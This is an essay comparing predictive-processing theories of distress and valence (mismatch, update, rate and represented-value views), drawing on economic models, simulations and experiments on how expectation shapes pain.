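In one simulation, agents searched for a lost object, as a person might search for a wallet. One agent was confident about where the object was, but wrong. It was calm until it looked there and found nothing, at which point the model classed its state as anger. For example, if an agent's preferences give a probability of 0.9 to seeing the object and 0.1 to not seeing it, an empty shelf gives a valence of about −2.1 when the agent was 95% sure of seeing the object, and about −0.5 when it was only 25% sure. *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) describes positive valence as a "pessimistic prediction error", meaning that things went better than the agent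 had forecast.

This formula gives the mismatch a sign by measuring it against preferences, but it has no term for the future beyond the present outcome. When a wallet is missing from its shelf, the formula gives the same number whether the wallet is in another room or at the bottom of a river. On the update view, this difference is most of what matters.

### News about later

Economists have written down a version with both parts. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Reference-Dependent Consumption Plans*, model a person whose well-being depends on what she consumes and also on recent changes in her beliefs about present and future consumption. In words, and leaving out the details of how they compare uncertain prospects, the model is

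well-being now = enjoyment now + reaction to surprises about now + reactions to news about later

In *Prospective Gain-Loss Utility*, Pagel calls the last two terms contemporaneous gain-loss utility, which is the reaction to present surprises, and prospective gain-loss utility, which is the reaction to changed expectations. A disappointing meal affects contemporaneous utility, while learning that a favourite restaurant will close next month affects prospective utility. A person can have both reactions on the same evening, so a theory of distress can include both.

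In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, bad news is more painful than good news is pleasant. Suppose that bad news counts double, and that the woman waiting to hear about the job gets an encouraging message on Monday, which raises her chances from 50% to 75%. The expected value of her year rises from 7 to 8.5. On Tuesday she learns that the message was meant for someone else, and the expected value returns to 7. Monday's gain counts as 1.5 and Tuesday's loss counts as 3, so she has had a bad week overall even though her outlook is the same as it was on Sunday.

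The model also allows news about consumption in the near future to matter more, which would explain why a cancelled dinner can upset someone more than a slightly smaller pension in thirty years. But Kőszegi and Rabin built it to explain how people plan their spending, so even if it predicts their choices well, that is only indirect evidence about how the news feels to them.

### Feeling bad before the revision is finished

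People often feel bad long before they have finished revising their expectations. Someone who loses her sense of smell in an accident may be upset the day her doctor tells her the loss is permanent, but for weeks she still lifts her coffee to her nose expecting to smell it. If distress were the lasting revision of her expectations, she should feel little of it on the first day, and it should build up slowly as her habits change.

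The best reply is that two different things change. Her *outlook*, how good she now expects her future to be, falls within seconds of her hearing the news. The *stored revision*, the lasting change in what she predicts in similar situations, takes much longer. The update view is much more plausible as a claim about outlook. Affective charge fits this reading because it changes as soon as an observation shifts the agent's beliefs about its plans, while the agent may need many trials to learn the maze's layout.

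On this reading, the update view differs from theories in which emotions exist to update the values people attach to things, and it allows for distress in a learner whose stored model never changes. It also makes sense of why the sadness of the woman with the coffee keeps returning. Each morning the old habit briefly restores a slightly better outlook, and the missing smell lowers it again.

One problem with the reply is that a fall in outlook is itself part of a negative reward prediction error, so we cannot tell from the speed of distress whether it belongs to the error or to the revision. The reply also does not help with the sour final note, since any slight fall in the listener's outlook happens because the note was unpleasant to hear.

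A related difficulty is that, on the update view, a simple animal with no representation of its future cannot be distressed, however badly it is injured, because it has no expectations to worsen. Affective charge requires even more, since the animal must also have beliefs about its own plans. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) proposes measuring valence without a generative model, as the rate at which a system's internal signals change how strongly its variables respond to one another. Nobody knows whether this or any other measure identifies feeling in simple animals. But if an animal that doesn't forecast can suffer, then suffering can't consist only of worsening expectations.

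### Whose future gets worse

Distress can't be just any revision towards expecting more bad experiences, because someone can make such a revision and remain indifferent. For example, a man who reads that a stranger in another country has lost her house in a flood now expects the world to contain more bad experiences. His revision may be large if he had thought the area was safe. He may feel a moment's pity, but he may also feel nothing.

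The obvious reply is that the definition concerns a person's own experiences. Sturgeon's examples all fit this reading, which also explains why the same news would upset the man if the house were his.

But a person can be distressed about a future that she won't experience. Suppose a dying mother learns that her young son has inherited a disease that will make him ill in his twenties. She expects to be dead within the month, so the news adds no bad experiences to her own future except the distress it causes. Yet it may upset her more than anything she has learned about her own illness.

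Sturgeon's reply in the comments fits this case better than the definition does. The mother wants her son to be healthy and has learned that he won't be. The man reading about the flood has at most a weak preference about a stranger's house. On this version, distress depends on what a person cares about, which need not include herself.

The change makes the view more accurate but less distinctive, because it brings the view close to older accounts that explain emotion in terms of belief and desire. The update view still adds to them the claim that the feeling should depend on the size of the change in expectation, not on how bad the situation is. A person who has long expected the worst should feel little when it is confirmed, even if her situation is terrible.

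### A circle in the definition

Sturgeon's definition explains bad feelings as revisions of expectations towards more "negative experiences", which are presumably experiences that feel bad. If so, the definition is circular as an explanation of what makes an experience feel bad.

The problem is worse than an untidy definition. Suppose that good and bad feelings consist entirely of revisions of this kind:

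feeling now = the total feeling she now expects in future − the total she expected a moment ago

Someone with consistent expectations cannot expect her own expectations to fall. If she knew on Monday that Tuesday's news would lower her outlook, she would lower it on Monday. So the revisions she foresees must average zero. If feelings are only revisions, the total future feeling she expects must always be zero too. She then has nothing to revise, so the formula implies that she never feels anything and that only people with inconsistent expectations could be happy or distressed.

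To avoid this result, the view needs something that is good or bad for a reason other than revision. Sturgeon's post already provides this, since it describes the brain's most basic reactions as pain, pleasure or indifference and treats preferences as static products of an organism's biology. Someone who discovers that margarine is toxic begins to find it disgusting, but only her model of margarine has changed, not her preference for being healthy. The revision concerns how well the world will satisfy existing preferences, so the definition doesn't have to mention feelings twice.

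The formal models have the same two layers. Kőszegi and Rabin include enjoyment of consumption as well as reactions to news, and Pattisapu and colleagues give their agent, before the search begins, a preference for seeing the object. Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, reviews an account of where living things get such preferences. On this account, the body's standing predictions, such as a temperature of 37 degrees, are innate "first priors", and everything else is good or bad for the organism in relation to them. Hesp and colleagues likewise present valence as tracking "subjective fitness", an internal estimate of how well the agent's model of action is working.

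Psychologists draw a distinction that also makes the update view less circular. Clayton McClure et al. explain in *Anticipated and anticipatory emotions* that anticipated emotions are the feelings people expect to have if an event happens, and anticipatory emotions are the ones they have now while imagining it. A patient may expect an operation to be painful (an anticipated feeling) and feel dread tonight (an anticipatory one). The update view could explain the dread by the expected pain without claiming to explain the pain in the same way.

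Innate priors alone don't explain distress. Krupnik reports an objection from the philosophical literature that predicting a state, however confidently, doesn't explain why an agent would act to bring it about instead of changing the prediction. A deer that expects to be safe and sees a wolf could revise its expectation and stay where it is. Krupnik answers that some predictions have priority because the organism's existence depends on them. This explains why natural selection would produce animals that act on those predictions, but not why failing to fulfil them should feel bad.

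Adding a second layer also creates a problem. If pain belongs to the basic layer and feels bad there, the pain of a burn is distress before the person revises any expectations, and worsening expectations explain only the additional distress. A defender could say that pain in the basic layer isn't distressing in itself, as the runner's burning legs suggest. But then it is hard to see why expecting more pain would distress anyone.

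## The view that distress depends on how fast error grows or shrinks

A man gets new glasses in the morning. With his old pair he seldom misjudged a step, so the error between where he expected the ground to be and where his foot met it was small, say 2. With the new pair the pavement seems to slope, and the error jumps to 6. It is still 6 at lunchtime. By evening his brain has begun to adjust to the lenses, and the error has fallen to 3.

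According to the *rate view*, a person's feelings depend on how prediction error is changing. Suppose a man puts on new glasses in the morning and his error jumps from 2 to 6, stays there until lunchtime, and falls to 3 by evening. If distress were the mismatch itself, he would feel bad all day. On the rate view, he feels bad when the error jumps, neutral at lunchtime, and relieved in the evening, even though the error is still larger than it was with his old glasses. Some versions also take account of the change he expected. If the optician had promised a fall of 4 by evening, a fall of 3 would disappoint him.

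| Time | Error | Distress, mismatch view | Feeling, simple rate view | Feeling, relative to the expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old glasses | 2 | 2 | | |
| New glasses on | 6 | 6 | −4 | −4 (he expected no change) |
| Lunchtime | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 (he expected no change) |
| Evening | 3 | 3 | +3 | −1 (he expected a fall of 4) |

The update view's prediction depends on how many good and bad days he now expects in the new glasses, which these numbers don't include.

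### Speed and acceleration

In symbols, the definition of valence that Joffily and Coricelli propose is a formal version of the simple rate view:

valence = −F′(t)

This view defines valence, or how good or bad a state feels, as −F′(t), where F is free energy and F′(t) is how fast it is rising at time t. The definition is meant to reconcile the theory that organisms minimise free energy with the older idea that people approach pleasure and avoid pain. Because valence depends only on the change in free energy, it is neutral when free energy is constant, however surprising the situation is.

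They then use the acceleration of free energy, F″(t), to separate emotions that have the same valence. When error rises faster and faster, as in 2, 3, 5, 9, they call it fear, because the agent seems to be heading for something worse. When error is still rising but the rise is slowing, as in 2, 6, 8, 9, they call it unhappiness, because most of the damage has already happened. Falling error is happiness if the fall is slowing, as in 9, 5, 3, 2, and hope if it is speeding up, as in 9, 8, 6, 2. Relief is the moment when a rising error begins to fall, and disappointment is the moment when a falling error begins to rise.

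Older theories separate these emotions by certainty, as in the example of Lucia and her train. Joffily and Coricelli left certainty out of their definitions, but found in 100 simulations that the emotions still differed in certainty. When the agent's world was stable, its uncertainty averaged 0.68 after hope or fear and 0.58 after happiness or unhappiness. When its world kept changing, the averages were 1.07 and 0.69. This gives the labels some support, though only in a simulated gambler.

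The definition of fear works better for a near miss in traffic than for months of dread before a trial. Joffily and Coricelli suggest that in anxiety the physical world seems normal while error about more abstract matters rises faster and faster. But an error can't accelerate for long without becoming enormous. If it rose by 1 on the first day, 2 on the second and so on, it would have risen by 4,095 after 90 days. The dread may instead come in bouts, with the error rising each time the person thinks about the trial and falling when she is distracted. But then she should also feel relief each time it falls, and people who dread something for months don't usually describe such relief.

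### Learning faster after bad feelings

In Joffily and Coricelli's main simulation, two agents learned how often a slot machine paid out a dollar. For the first 100 plays, it paid out half the time. For the next 120, its chance of paying out switched between 90% and 10% every 20 plays. The last 100 plays repeated the first 100 outcomes in order. A good learner should revise its estimate slowly while the odds are stable and quickly while they keep switching.

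One agent estimated how changeable the machine was and adjusted its learning accordingly. The other assumed that the odds never changed, but its valence affected how sure it was of its estimate. It became less sure when free energy rose and surer when free energy fell. It also had a "mood", a constant that made it more or less sure all the time.

With its mood and its sensitivity to valence both set to zero, the second agent settled on odds of about 50% and missed the swings completely. A slightly negative mood was enough to make it track them about as well as the first agent. Sensitivity to valence made it faster and more accurate. It also became steady again in the last 100 plays, while the first agent was less stable then than at the start. A very low mood would have been harmful, because an agent that is always extremely unsure can't tell a stable machine from a changeable one.

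In the example of the restaurant with the erratic kitchen, the customer's uncertainty about the restaurant's usual standard is 0.9 after one disappointing meal, and individual meals vary by 9. The next meal should therefore move her estimate by 0.9/9.9, or one eleventh, of the error. If the unpleasantness of the first meal raises her uncertainty to 3, the next meal will move her estimate by 3/12, or a quarter, of the error.

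The bad feeling comes before the revision and enlarges it, so the two cannot be the same thing. Joffily and Coricelli could still mark the plays on which the agent with zero sensitivity had negative valence, even though that valence had no effect on what it learned. The update view cannot explain this agent's negative valence unless its expectations also happened to worsen on exactly those plays.

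### Progress compared with expectations

Van de Cruys (2017), in *Affective Value in the Predictive Mind*, also locates valence in changes in prediction error, and explicitly claims that valence is those changes rather than something the brain adds to them. For example, a bowl of soup reduces a large bodily error in someone who has not eaten all day and a small one in someone who has just had lunch, and the first person enjoys it more.

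Van de Cruys cites two experiments that are more informative. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink, which is difficult when the word "red" is printed in blue. Such mismatches are mildly unpleasant, but Schouppe and colleagues found in 2014 that people felt better after solving one than after an easy item with no mismatch. This result fits the view well, because a large error is followed by a large fall in error, but it also fits with people being satisfied at having managed something hard.

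In a 2011 experiment by Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka, monkeys worked to see cues that reduced their uncertainty about a coming reward, even though seeing them didn't change the reward. Good and bad news balance out, so on average the cues don't change how much reward a monkey expects, and the update view doesn't explain this choice by itself. The rate view does, if reducing uncertainty is pleasant. But the experiment measured what the monkeys chose, and they might have sought information because it is usually useful.

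The simple rate view also predicts too much feeling. A person walking down a street reduces small errors with every step and mostly feels nothing in particular. Van de Cruys therefore adopts an idea from the psychologists Carver and Scheier, who proposed in 1990 that emotion depends on whether progress towards a goal is faster or slower than expected:

feeling = actual fall in error − expected fall in error

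They compare the error to the distance left on a journey, its rate of change to speed, and a change in that rate to acceleration. Someone with a large error can feel good because it is falling quickly, like a driver who is far from home but moving fast. Someone with a small error can feel bad because it has stopped falling, like a driver stuck in traffic close to home. Van de Cruys applies this formula mainly to noticeable emotions and allows that steady progress may produce a quiet sense of well-being.

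A person who always expects rapid progress will often be disappointed, even if she is improving faster than everyone around her, and getting used to rapid progress will make her enjoy it less because she comes to expect it. The formula also handles the dark room problem better than the mismatch view does. An empty room offers no errors to reduce, so an agent that expects progress will be dissatisfied there, whether or not it predicts variety for its own sake. If the agent could learn to expect no progress, however, it would become content with the room.

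### Error that cannot be reduced

Sturgeon's post also describes suffering in terms of being unable to minimise prediction error, which suggests a continuing failure rather than a single mismatch. The man with new glasses is in this situation at lunchtime. He has been trying to walk normally for hours, and the error is still 6. Most people would expect him to be more irritated by then, but the simple rate view implies that he feels neutral.

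The version with expectations gives a better answer. If he expects the error to fall by 1 every hour and it doesn't fall, he is disappointed again each hour. His distress lasts as long as he keeps expecting the improvement.

In *Mental distress through the prism of predictive processing theory* (2021), Van de Cruys and Van Dessel use predictive processing to explain how distress develops into disorders of mood and motivation, with an emphasis on uncertainty and control. Lack of control fits the idea of irreducible error well, since a person without control has no actions left that could bring the world closer to what she predicts. They also consider how treatment could help people learn new beliefs that relieve suffering. A new belief could either open up a way to reduce the error or change the prediction that produces it. Telling the man to hold the handrail would do the first, and telling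 him that strong lenses always distort the floor a little would do the second.

Miller, Rietveld and Kiverstein (2021), in *The Predictive Dynamics of Happiness and Well-Being*, likewise treat valence as the change in prediction errors over time. They argue that mental health depends on using that feeling to regulate action, which helps people avoid rigid patterns of thinking and behaving. On this account, a period of distress can be useful because a person can learn from it that her current approach has stopped working.

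The difficult case for this view is someone who has given up. Once the man accepts that he will never adjust to the glasses, he expects no progress, so he can't fall short of his expectations and his distress should end. That is plausible for glasses, but the enslaved man in Sturgeon's post may expect no improvement at all, and he still suffers. Van de Cruys suggests that genes partly fix how much progress people expect, so perhaps part of him keeps expecting progress whatever he experiences. That may be true, but it explains his suffering by comparing his situation with a standing demand, just as the mismatch view had to do for the prisoner in the dark cell.

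### The expected rate as the feeling

Fernandez Velasco and Loev (2020) raise a different problem in *Affective experience in the predictive mind*. Feelings are conscious, and on a leading account of consciousness within predictive processing, a person experiences the prediction that her brain currently rates as most probable. Errors correct predictions, but neither errors nor the speed at which they change are predictions. So if this account is right, a person's brain could reduce error at any speed without her feeling anything.

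Their solution, Affective Inference Theory, is that valence is the *expected* rate of error reduction. The brain predicts how quickly its errors will shrink or grow, and this can be conscious because it is a prediction. The theory also explains what feelings are about. A hiker who meets a bear expects her errors to grow, and her brain infers that the bear is the most likely cause, so she fears the bear rather than the trees behind it.

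Van de Cruys's formula subtracts the expected rate of progress, whereas Fernandez Velasco and Loev identify the feeling with that rate. The optician's promise should therefore affect the man in opposite ways. According to Fernandez Velasco and Loev, it makes him feel good in the morning because he expects rapid progress. According to Van de Cruys, it makes him feel worse in the evening because his progress falls short. Both effects could be real, since they come at different times. The theories disagree more sharply about someone who expects fast progress and progresses exactly as fast as she expects. She should feel very good according to Fernandez Velasco and Loev, but at most quietly content according to Van de Cruys.

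Affective Inference Theory is close to the update view because it treats valence as a forecast. If unmet preferences count as errors, someone who expects her errors to grow expects a worse future. But that expectation can last after she has finished revising her beliefs. A woman awaiting trial may have learned nothing new for weeks and still expect things to get worse. The theory explains her dread without requiring fresh bad news or an error that accelerates for months.

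The argument from consciousness is less secure than the theory it supports. It depends on the claim that only predictions are conscious, and someone who rejects that claim has no reason to prefer the expected rate to the actual one. The argument also doesn't explain why expecting errors to grow should feel bad rather than simply provide neutral information.

### Movement towards one's own end

In the theories so far, error depends on what an agent predicts or prefers, and whoever builds the model usually chooses those predictions and preferences. In *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale*, Balduzzi proposes death as the reference point instead. He keeps the idea that valence is a rate but replaces prediction error with a body's movement towards or away from death.

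The measure is how responsive a system's actions are overall, from the firing of neurons to the movement of limbs. A dead animal's responsiveness is zero. Valence is the rate at which the logarithm of responsiveness rises or falls, counting only changes that come through the body's internal signals, such as pain receptors, hunger signals and forecasts of its energy reserves. This restriction to internal signals explains why some serious damage doesn't hurt. A stroke can destroy a large part of the cortex painlessly because brain tissue has no pain receptors. General anaesthesia reduces responsiveness faster than almost anything else, but it doesn't feel terrible because the drug acts directly and not through the signals that would indicate damage.

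Because of the logarithm, the same loss has a larger effect when less remains. In one of Balduzzi's simulated bodies, responsiveness depends on an energy reserve E through the factor E/(E + E₀). If the constant E₀ is 1, a fall in the reserve from 10 to 9 lowers the logarithm by about 0.01, while a fall from 2 to 1 lowers it by about 0.29. This is an attractive explanation of hunger. Someone who skipped lunch minds learning that dinner will be an hour late more than someone who ate, even though both made the same forecasting error.

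Another simulation used a cue that came five steps before a drain on the reserve. Once the body's forecast included the cue, its valence turned negative at the cue instead of at the drain. When a false cue appeared, valence fell and then turned positive once the cue ended, although the reserve had barely changed. A forecast is enough to produce both dread and relief, as the update view also holds, but their strength depends on how close the body is to dying.

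The proposal also limits which systems can have feelings. A language model has no valence on this account, because nothing it does keeps its power supply going. A robot that recharges its own battery doesn't qualify either if it runs at full responsiveness until the battery dies.

Some distress is hard to fit into this scheme. The sour note at the end of a concert doesn't bring anyone closer to death, and the news of her son's disease need not shorten the dying mother's life. Balduzzi could say that such news sets off bodily signals that reduce responsiveness, whatever the news is about. But then the body's reaction would explain all of the distress, and we would still need to explain why this news sets it off and other news doesn't. Falling asleep is also a problem for the proposal, because it reduces responsiveness but usually feels pleasant. The proposal has to say that this drop doesn't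 come through internal signals, even though tiredness seems to be one.

### Over what stretch of time?

The rate at which error changes depends on the period over which it is measured. By evening, the man's error has fallen by 3 since lunchtime but risen by 1 since he took off his old glasses, so he should be relieved on the first comparison and slightly distressed on the second. Joffily and Coricelli's equation avoids choosing a period by using the rate at a single instant, but errors in the brain presumably fluctuate with every glance and footstep, and moods don't. In their simulation, they compared each play with the one before, which suits a slot machine but not an ordinary afternoon, which isn't divided into plays.

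The higher levels of a predictive model track slower changes, so each level could have its own timescale. Error would grow or shrink over a fraction of a second in a stumble and over years in a failing career. This is sensible, but distress would then depend on many rates of change in error instead of one.

On the simple rate view, a person's total feeling over a period depends only on the error at the start and the error at the end. The man's feelings over the day add up to −4 + 0 + 3 = −1, which is his starting error of 2 minus his final error of 3. If the lenses had kept his error at 6 for a year before it dropped back to 2, his year would have been neutral overall, just as if he had worn them for a minute, yet anyone would choose the minute. Steady pain is a more serious case of the same problem. The version with expected progress can avoid this result, because he can keep falling short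 of the progress he expects for as long as the error stays high, but only if he never stops expecting it to fall.

### Many rates, one feeling

The rate view also can't explain why only a rejection would hurt the woman waiting for news of the job, who thinks her chances are even. Her error about which email she will receive rises and falls by the same amount whichever one arrives.

Joffily and Coricelli answer cases like this by giving each level of the model its own valence. When an old friend who lives far away appears at the door, the visit violates expectations about where people are, which is unpleasant at that level, but fulfils a more abstract expectation of being close to loved ones, which is pleasant. When a cyclist is about to hit a pedestrian, the bicycle moves as the pedestrian expects from the laws of physics, but its approach violates her expectation of being safe in the street.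 Similarly, the rejection email could violate a high-level expectation of having a good career.

Joffily and Coricelli don't say how to combine the levels into one feeling. Suppose the friend's arrival raises the error about people's whereabouts from 1 to 5 and lowers the error about closeness from 6 to 3. The valences are −4 and +3, which add up to −1, so the visit should be slightly unpleasant. If the higher level counts four times as much as the lower one, the weighted average is 0.2 × (−4) + 0.8 × 3 = +1.6, so the visit should be pleasant. Joffily and Coricelli suspect that felt valence depends more on the higher levels, but if researchers can choose the weights afterwards, they can make the theory fit any reaction. Joffily and Coricelli acknowledge this problem and say researchers should test the theory with a particular generative model. Researchers could fit a model to a person's choices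 in a task, calculate how its free energy changes, and see whether those changes match the person's reported feelings. This would be a fair test if they also fixed the weights in advance.

Van de Cruys also limits the combinations by proposing that the brain compares errors only within one domain. Robotics researchers have pointed out that without this restriction, a robot could reward itself by looking away from a leaf blowing in the wind, which is hard to predict, and staring at a white wall, which is easy. The restriction makes sense, but people do get relief from looking away, and Van de Cruys himself mentions averting the eyes as a way of restoring the expected rate of progress. If a viewer who covers her eyes during a horror film has only moved to an easier domain, like the robot, the theory needs to explain why her relief is real.

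Balduzzi combines changes by weighting each part of the system by its share of the total squared responsiveness, so a 1% fall in one of ten equal parts counts a tenth as much as a 1% fall in all of them. A toothache can still be severe under this rule because pain signals affect the whole body. The rule has an advantage over unspecified weights because it can be shown to be wrong, but so far Balduzzi has applied it only to simulated bodies.

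Jiang (2025) argues that no function of prediction errors can fully explain valence, because valence also requires a person to judge what a situation means for her. If two colleagues read the same rejection email, their errors about its wording may rise and fall together, even though only one of them has lost a job she wanted. A rate theorist can reply that the applicant's model also includes a higher-level expectation about her own life, which the email violates. But then whether she feels good or bad depends on what that expectation is about, and the rate determines only how strong the feeling is and when it comes.

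## Pain that is fully expected, and the view that distress lies in what is represented

A woman wakes up on a Sunday with a toothache, and her dentist doesn't open until Monday. By the afternoon she knows exactly what the next hour will be like. She expects the pain to be 6 out of 10 and it is 6, so the tooth still hurts even though her prediction error is zero. She has nothing to revise, because she already expected to feel like this until Monday. The error isn't changing either, and she isn't falling short of any progress she hoped for.

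Fully expected pain is a problem for the mismatch, update and rate views alike. Real toothaches throb, so small prediction errors remain, but they can't account for all of the pain. If they did, a perfectly steady toothache wouldn't hurt, and a patient could stop a throbbing one from hurting by learning its rhythm. Defenders of the update view can say that pain is one of a basic set of things that feel bad before any expectations are revised, but then their view doesn't explain why the toothache hurts.

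On the *represented-value view*, distress lies in what the brain represents, for example that the woman's jaw is in a bad state. Someone who stares at a red wall keeps seeing red long after the wall has stopped surprising her. Errors may have helped her brain settle on "red", but she sees the colour, not the errors. If pain works the same way, it can last as long as the brain represents something as wrong.

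### Feeling as an estimate of the body's state

Interoception is the sensing of the body's internal condition, such as heartbeat, hunger or injury. Anil Seth's work on "interoceptive inference" (2013) and Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion (2017) apply predictive processing to it. *Valence Computation as Higher-order Inference via Conceptual Self-Processing* (Jiang and Luo, 2025) describes such theories as treating emotions as inferences, in which the brain combines signals from the body and the world with what it already expects. On this view, a feeling is something like the brain's best estimate of how the body is doing and why.

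Suppose the signal from the tooth has a value of 6 and a precision of 3, and the woman expected 8 with a precision of 1. The estimate is the average weighted by precision, (3 × 6 + 1 × 8)/4 = 6.5. An hour later she expects 6 and the signal is still 6, so the error is zero and the estimate is 6. Theorists in this tradition also describe emotions as arising from prediction errors, which leaves open whether people feel the error or only the estimate it helped to produce. The toothache is a good reason to think they feel the estimate.

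An estimate of the body's state doesn't explain why the state feels bad, since the same heart rate can accompany pleasure or fear. Barrett proposes that the brain interprets bodily signals using what it knows about the situation. A parachutist's heart pounds as she jumps, and whether she is thrilled or terrified depends on whether she believes her parachute works. But the belief that she is about to die is also a representation, and we still need to explain why having it is unpleasant.

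### Representing badness or giving a command

In *On Valence* (2023), Carruthers compares two philosophical accounts of what makes pain unpleasant. Both sides accept that pain has a sensory part, which represents where the body is damaged or at risk, and a separate unpleasant part. *Evaluativists*, including Carruthers, hold that the unpleasant part represents something as bad. This representation comes in degrees and doesn't use concepts, much as people can see that one pile of sand is larger than another without measuring either. *Imperativists* hold that the unpleasant part is a command, "less of this!", which can be more or less urgent. In *Valence and Value* (2018), Carruthers considers a third view, that unpleasantness is an intrinsic quality of experience with no content, and finds it less plausible than the view that unpleasantness represents something.

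The command theory easily explains why pain moves people to act, since a command is directed at action. Carruthers replies that the urge to act has a different source. When a hiker sees a bear, her appraisal of the danger both prepares her legs to run and produces the unpleasantness of fear, and neither effect has to cause the other. On his view, the unpleasantness mainly affects her decisions, as she imagines her options and reacts to each. *Pleasure and Desire*, a blog post connected with his 2024 book *Human Motives*, adds that holding back an urge to act can itself be unpleasant because it takes effort.

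Carruthers has two further worries about commands aimed at one's own experience. First, such a command refers to a mental state. Snails can learn what is good and bad for them, but few people would say that they have thoughts about their own minds. He concedes that this isn't decisive, because the command could refer to the experience simply as "this", as pointing does, without any concept of experience. Second, if unpleasantness underlies all decisions and is always a demand for less of a certain experience, then a father who pulls his daughter out of the road is acting to reduce his own fear.

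Imperativists have replied to Carruthers. Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, argues that imperativism, which treats unpleasantness as a command to have less of that same experience, meets Carruthers's own standards for a theory of valence better than evaluativism does. Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, consider general theories of what gives a mental state its content. They apply the best of these, in their judgement, to the role of unpleasant states in the mind, and conclude that the content of these states is a command. Carruthers uses theories of the same kind to argue that unpleasantness must at least carry information about what is good or bad for the organism, even if it is also a command.

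Painkillers seem to favour the view that pain is a command, "less of this!", over the evaluativist view that pain represents part of the body as being in a bad state. Suppose a woman takes a pill that eases her pain but leaves the abscess in her jaw untouched. If her pain is a command, she has obeyed it. If it represents her jaw as bad, the pill has only stopped her from noticing something that is still bad, and it is odd that taking it seems such a good idea. An evaluativist can reasonably reply that the pain is also bad in its own right, because it ruins her sleep and concentration, but this reply makes pain bad for reasons beyond what it represents.

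The two theories agree more than they disagree about where distress lies. Neither requires the pain to be unexpected, because a jaw can be in a bad state even when nothing about it is surprising, and a command that nobody has managed to obey still applies once it is familiar.

Carruthers also describes valence as coming before the error in learning, because the brain needs an outcome's valence to work out how much better or worse it felt than expected. If the woman's pain has a value of −6 and she expected −6, the difference is zero, but the pain's valence is still −6. This valence corresponds to r, the reward just received, in the formula for reward prediction error.

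Someone who locates distress in the error could answer that the −6 is unconscious and that people feel only the difference. Carruthers himself allows that valence can be unconscious. But this answer implies that the woman feels nothing on Sunday afternoon, and she would say that she feels something.

### Expecting pain makes it stronger

The toothache is a thought experiment, but laboratory experiments can hold the painful stimulus constant and change what people expect. Jepma, Koban and colleagues (2018) did this in two experiments, reported in *Behavioural and neural evidence for self-reinforcing expectancy effects on pain*. People first learned to associate certain cues with symbols for high or low temperatures, and later saw the cues before painful heat. *Hacking the Predictive Mind* describes an experiment with this design in which the cues were abstract shapes and the symbols were drawings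 of thermometers with the mercury high or low. In the test, a pad heated each person's forearm or lower leg by the same amount after every shape, but participants weren't told this. They rated the pain they expected and then the pain they felt.

Both the pain people felt and their brain's response to the heat shifted towards the pain they expected. At the same level of heat, people who expected a lot of pain felt more than people who expected little.

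The mismatch view predicts something else. Suppose the heat would feel like 6 to someone with no particular expectation. A person who expects 8 and a person who expects 4 are then both wrong by 2. If distress were the size of the error, they would be equally distressed. If only worse-than-expected errors counted, the person who expects 4 would be more distressed, because the heat is worse than that person expected and milder than the other expected. But the person who expects 8 feels more pain, which neither version of the view predicts.

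The update view has the same difficulty, since the heat is bad news after the low cue and good news after the high one. A defender could reply that the high cue was itself bad news, so the person who saw it was already upset when the heat began. But if both people expected 6 before their cues, the expectation of the person who saw the high cue rises to 8 and returns to 6, while the other person's falls to 4 and returns to 6. The revisions cancel out for both over the whole trial, and the revision at the moment of the heat still wrongly predicts more distress after the low cue.

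An estimate that combines the signal with the expectation gives the observed result directly. If the signal is 6 and the two have equal weight, a person who expects 8 feels 7 and a person who expects 4 feels 5.

Expectations can also affect pain when they don't come from an experimenter's cues. In *Pain modulation by self-generated expectations* (2025), Mourkojannis, Wolf and colleagues asked 42 people to lighten their expectations of a coming pain, strengthen them, or leave them alone, and the pain people reported differed across the three kinds of trial. In *Prefrontal rTMS modulates dynamic expectancy processes to shape subsequent pain experience* (2026), magnetic stimulation of a region at the front of the brain changed felt pain indirectly, by changing how much pain people expected. That conclusion rests on a statistical analysis of which change accounted for which, but the study intervened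 on the brain instead of giving people a hint. The effects of expectation may also last, since *Self-Selected Versus Assigned Emotion Regulation in Pain Expectancy* (2026) cites research in which they persisted for up to a week.

### Expectations that sustain themselves

In a talk on what appear to be the same experiments, Jepma (2015) reported that the effect of the cues did not fade over time, even though people should eventually learn that the shapes do not predict the heat if the heat never changes. Jepma and colleagues found two reasons why such expectations persist.

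Expecting pain changes how much it hurts, which weakens the evidence against the expectation. Suppose someone expects a pain of 8 and feels 7, though the heat alone would have felt like 6. Her error is −1 instead of −2, so with a learning rate of 0.2 she lowers her expectation to 7.8 instead of 7.6. In an account from the Association of American Universities, Tor Wager, the senior author, describes a feedback loop in which the more pain people expect, the more strongly their brains respond to it, and the stronger response leads them to expect more.

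The other reason is a bias in learning. After a high-pain cue, people revised their expectations more when the pain was worse than expected than when it was milder, and after a low-pain cue they did the reverse. Take hypothetical learning rates of 0.3 for errors that confirm the cue and 0.1 for errors that contradict it. A person who expects 7 after a high-pain cue and feels 8 then raises her expectation to 7.3. If she next feels 6.3, an equally large error in the other direction, her expectation falls only to 7.2, which is still higher than where it started.

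In the University of Amsterdam's *Expectations influence both pain perception and learning about pain* (2018), Jepma describes a patient who expects walking to hurt after surgery. One day it doesn't, but the patient attributes this to coincidence instead of recovery. Jepma suggests that such processes may contribute to chronic pain. If so, some people remain in pain while barely revising their expectations, and revising them more would reduce their pain.

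### Predictable and unpredictable pain

Mismatch could still add to pain without accounting for all of it. A direct test is to give people the same pain with and without accurate warning. In *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations*, Habermann and Büchel (2025) applied four-second bursts of weak, medium and strong heat to people's forearms. In some runs the person chose each intensity, in others a computer chose and announced it, and in others the computer chose it without announcing it. People rated the pain from 0 to 100, 59 of them in a brain scanner.

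| Heat (scanner sample) | Chosen | Announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 9.4 | 12.2 | 18.5 |
| Strong | 68.7 | 67.2 | 65.6 |

Weak heat hurt more when it was unannounced, and strong heat hurt slightly less. If mismatch made pain worse, unannounced heat should have hurt more at both intensities. Habermann and Büchel's explanation is that people who don't know what is coming expect a medium intensity, which raises their estimate of weak heat and lowers their estimate of strong heat. People who do know have a more precise expectation. Those who chose the heat seem to have an even more precise one, and their ratings also varied less from trial to trial.

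*Predictability modulates the anticipation and perception of pain* (2019) found the same pattern earlier. People rated strong pain higher (P = 0.001) and weak pain lower (P < 0.001) when they were certain which they would get than when they weren't.

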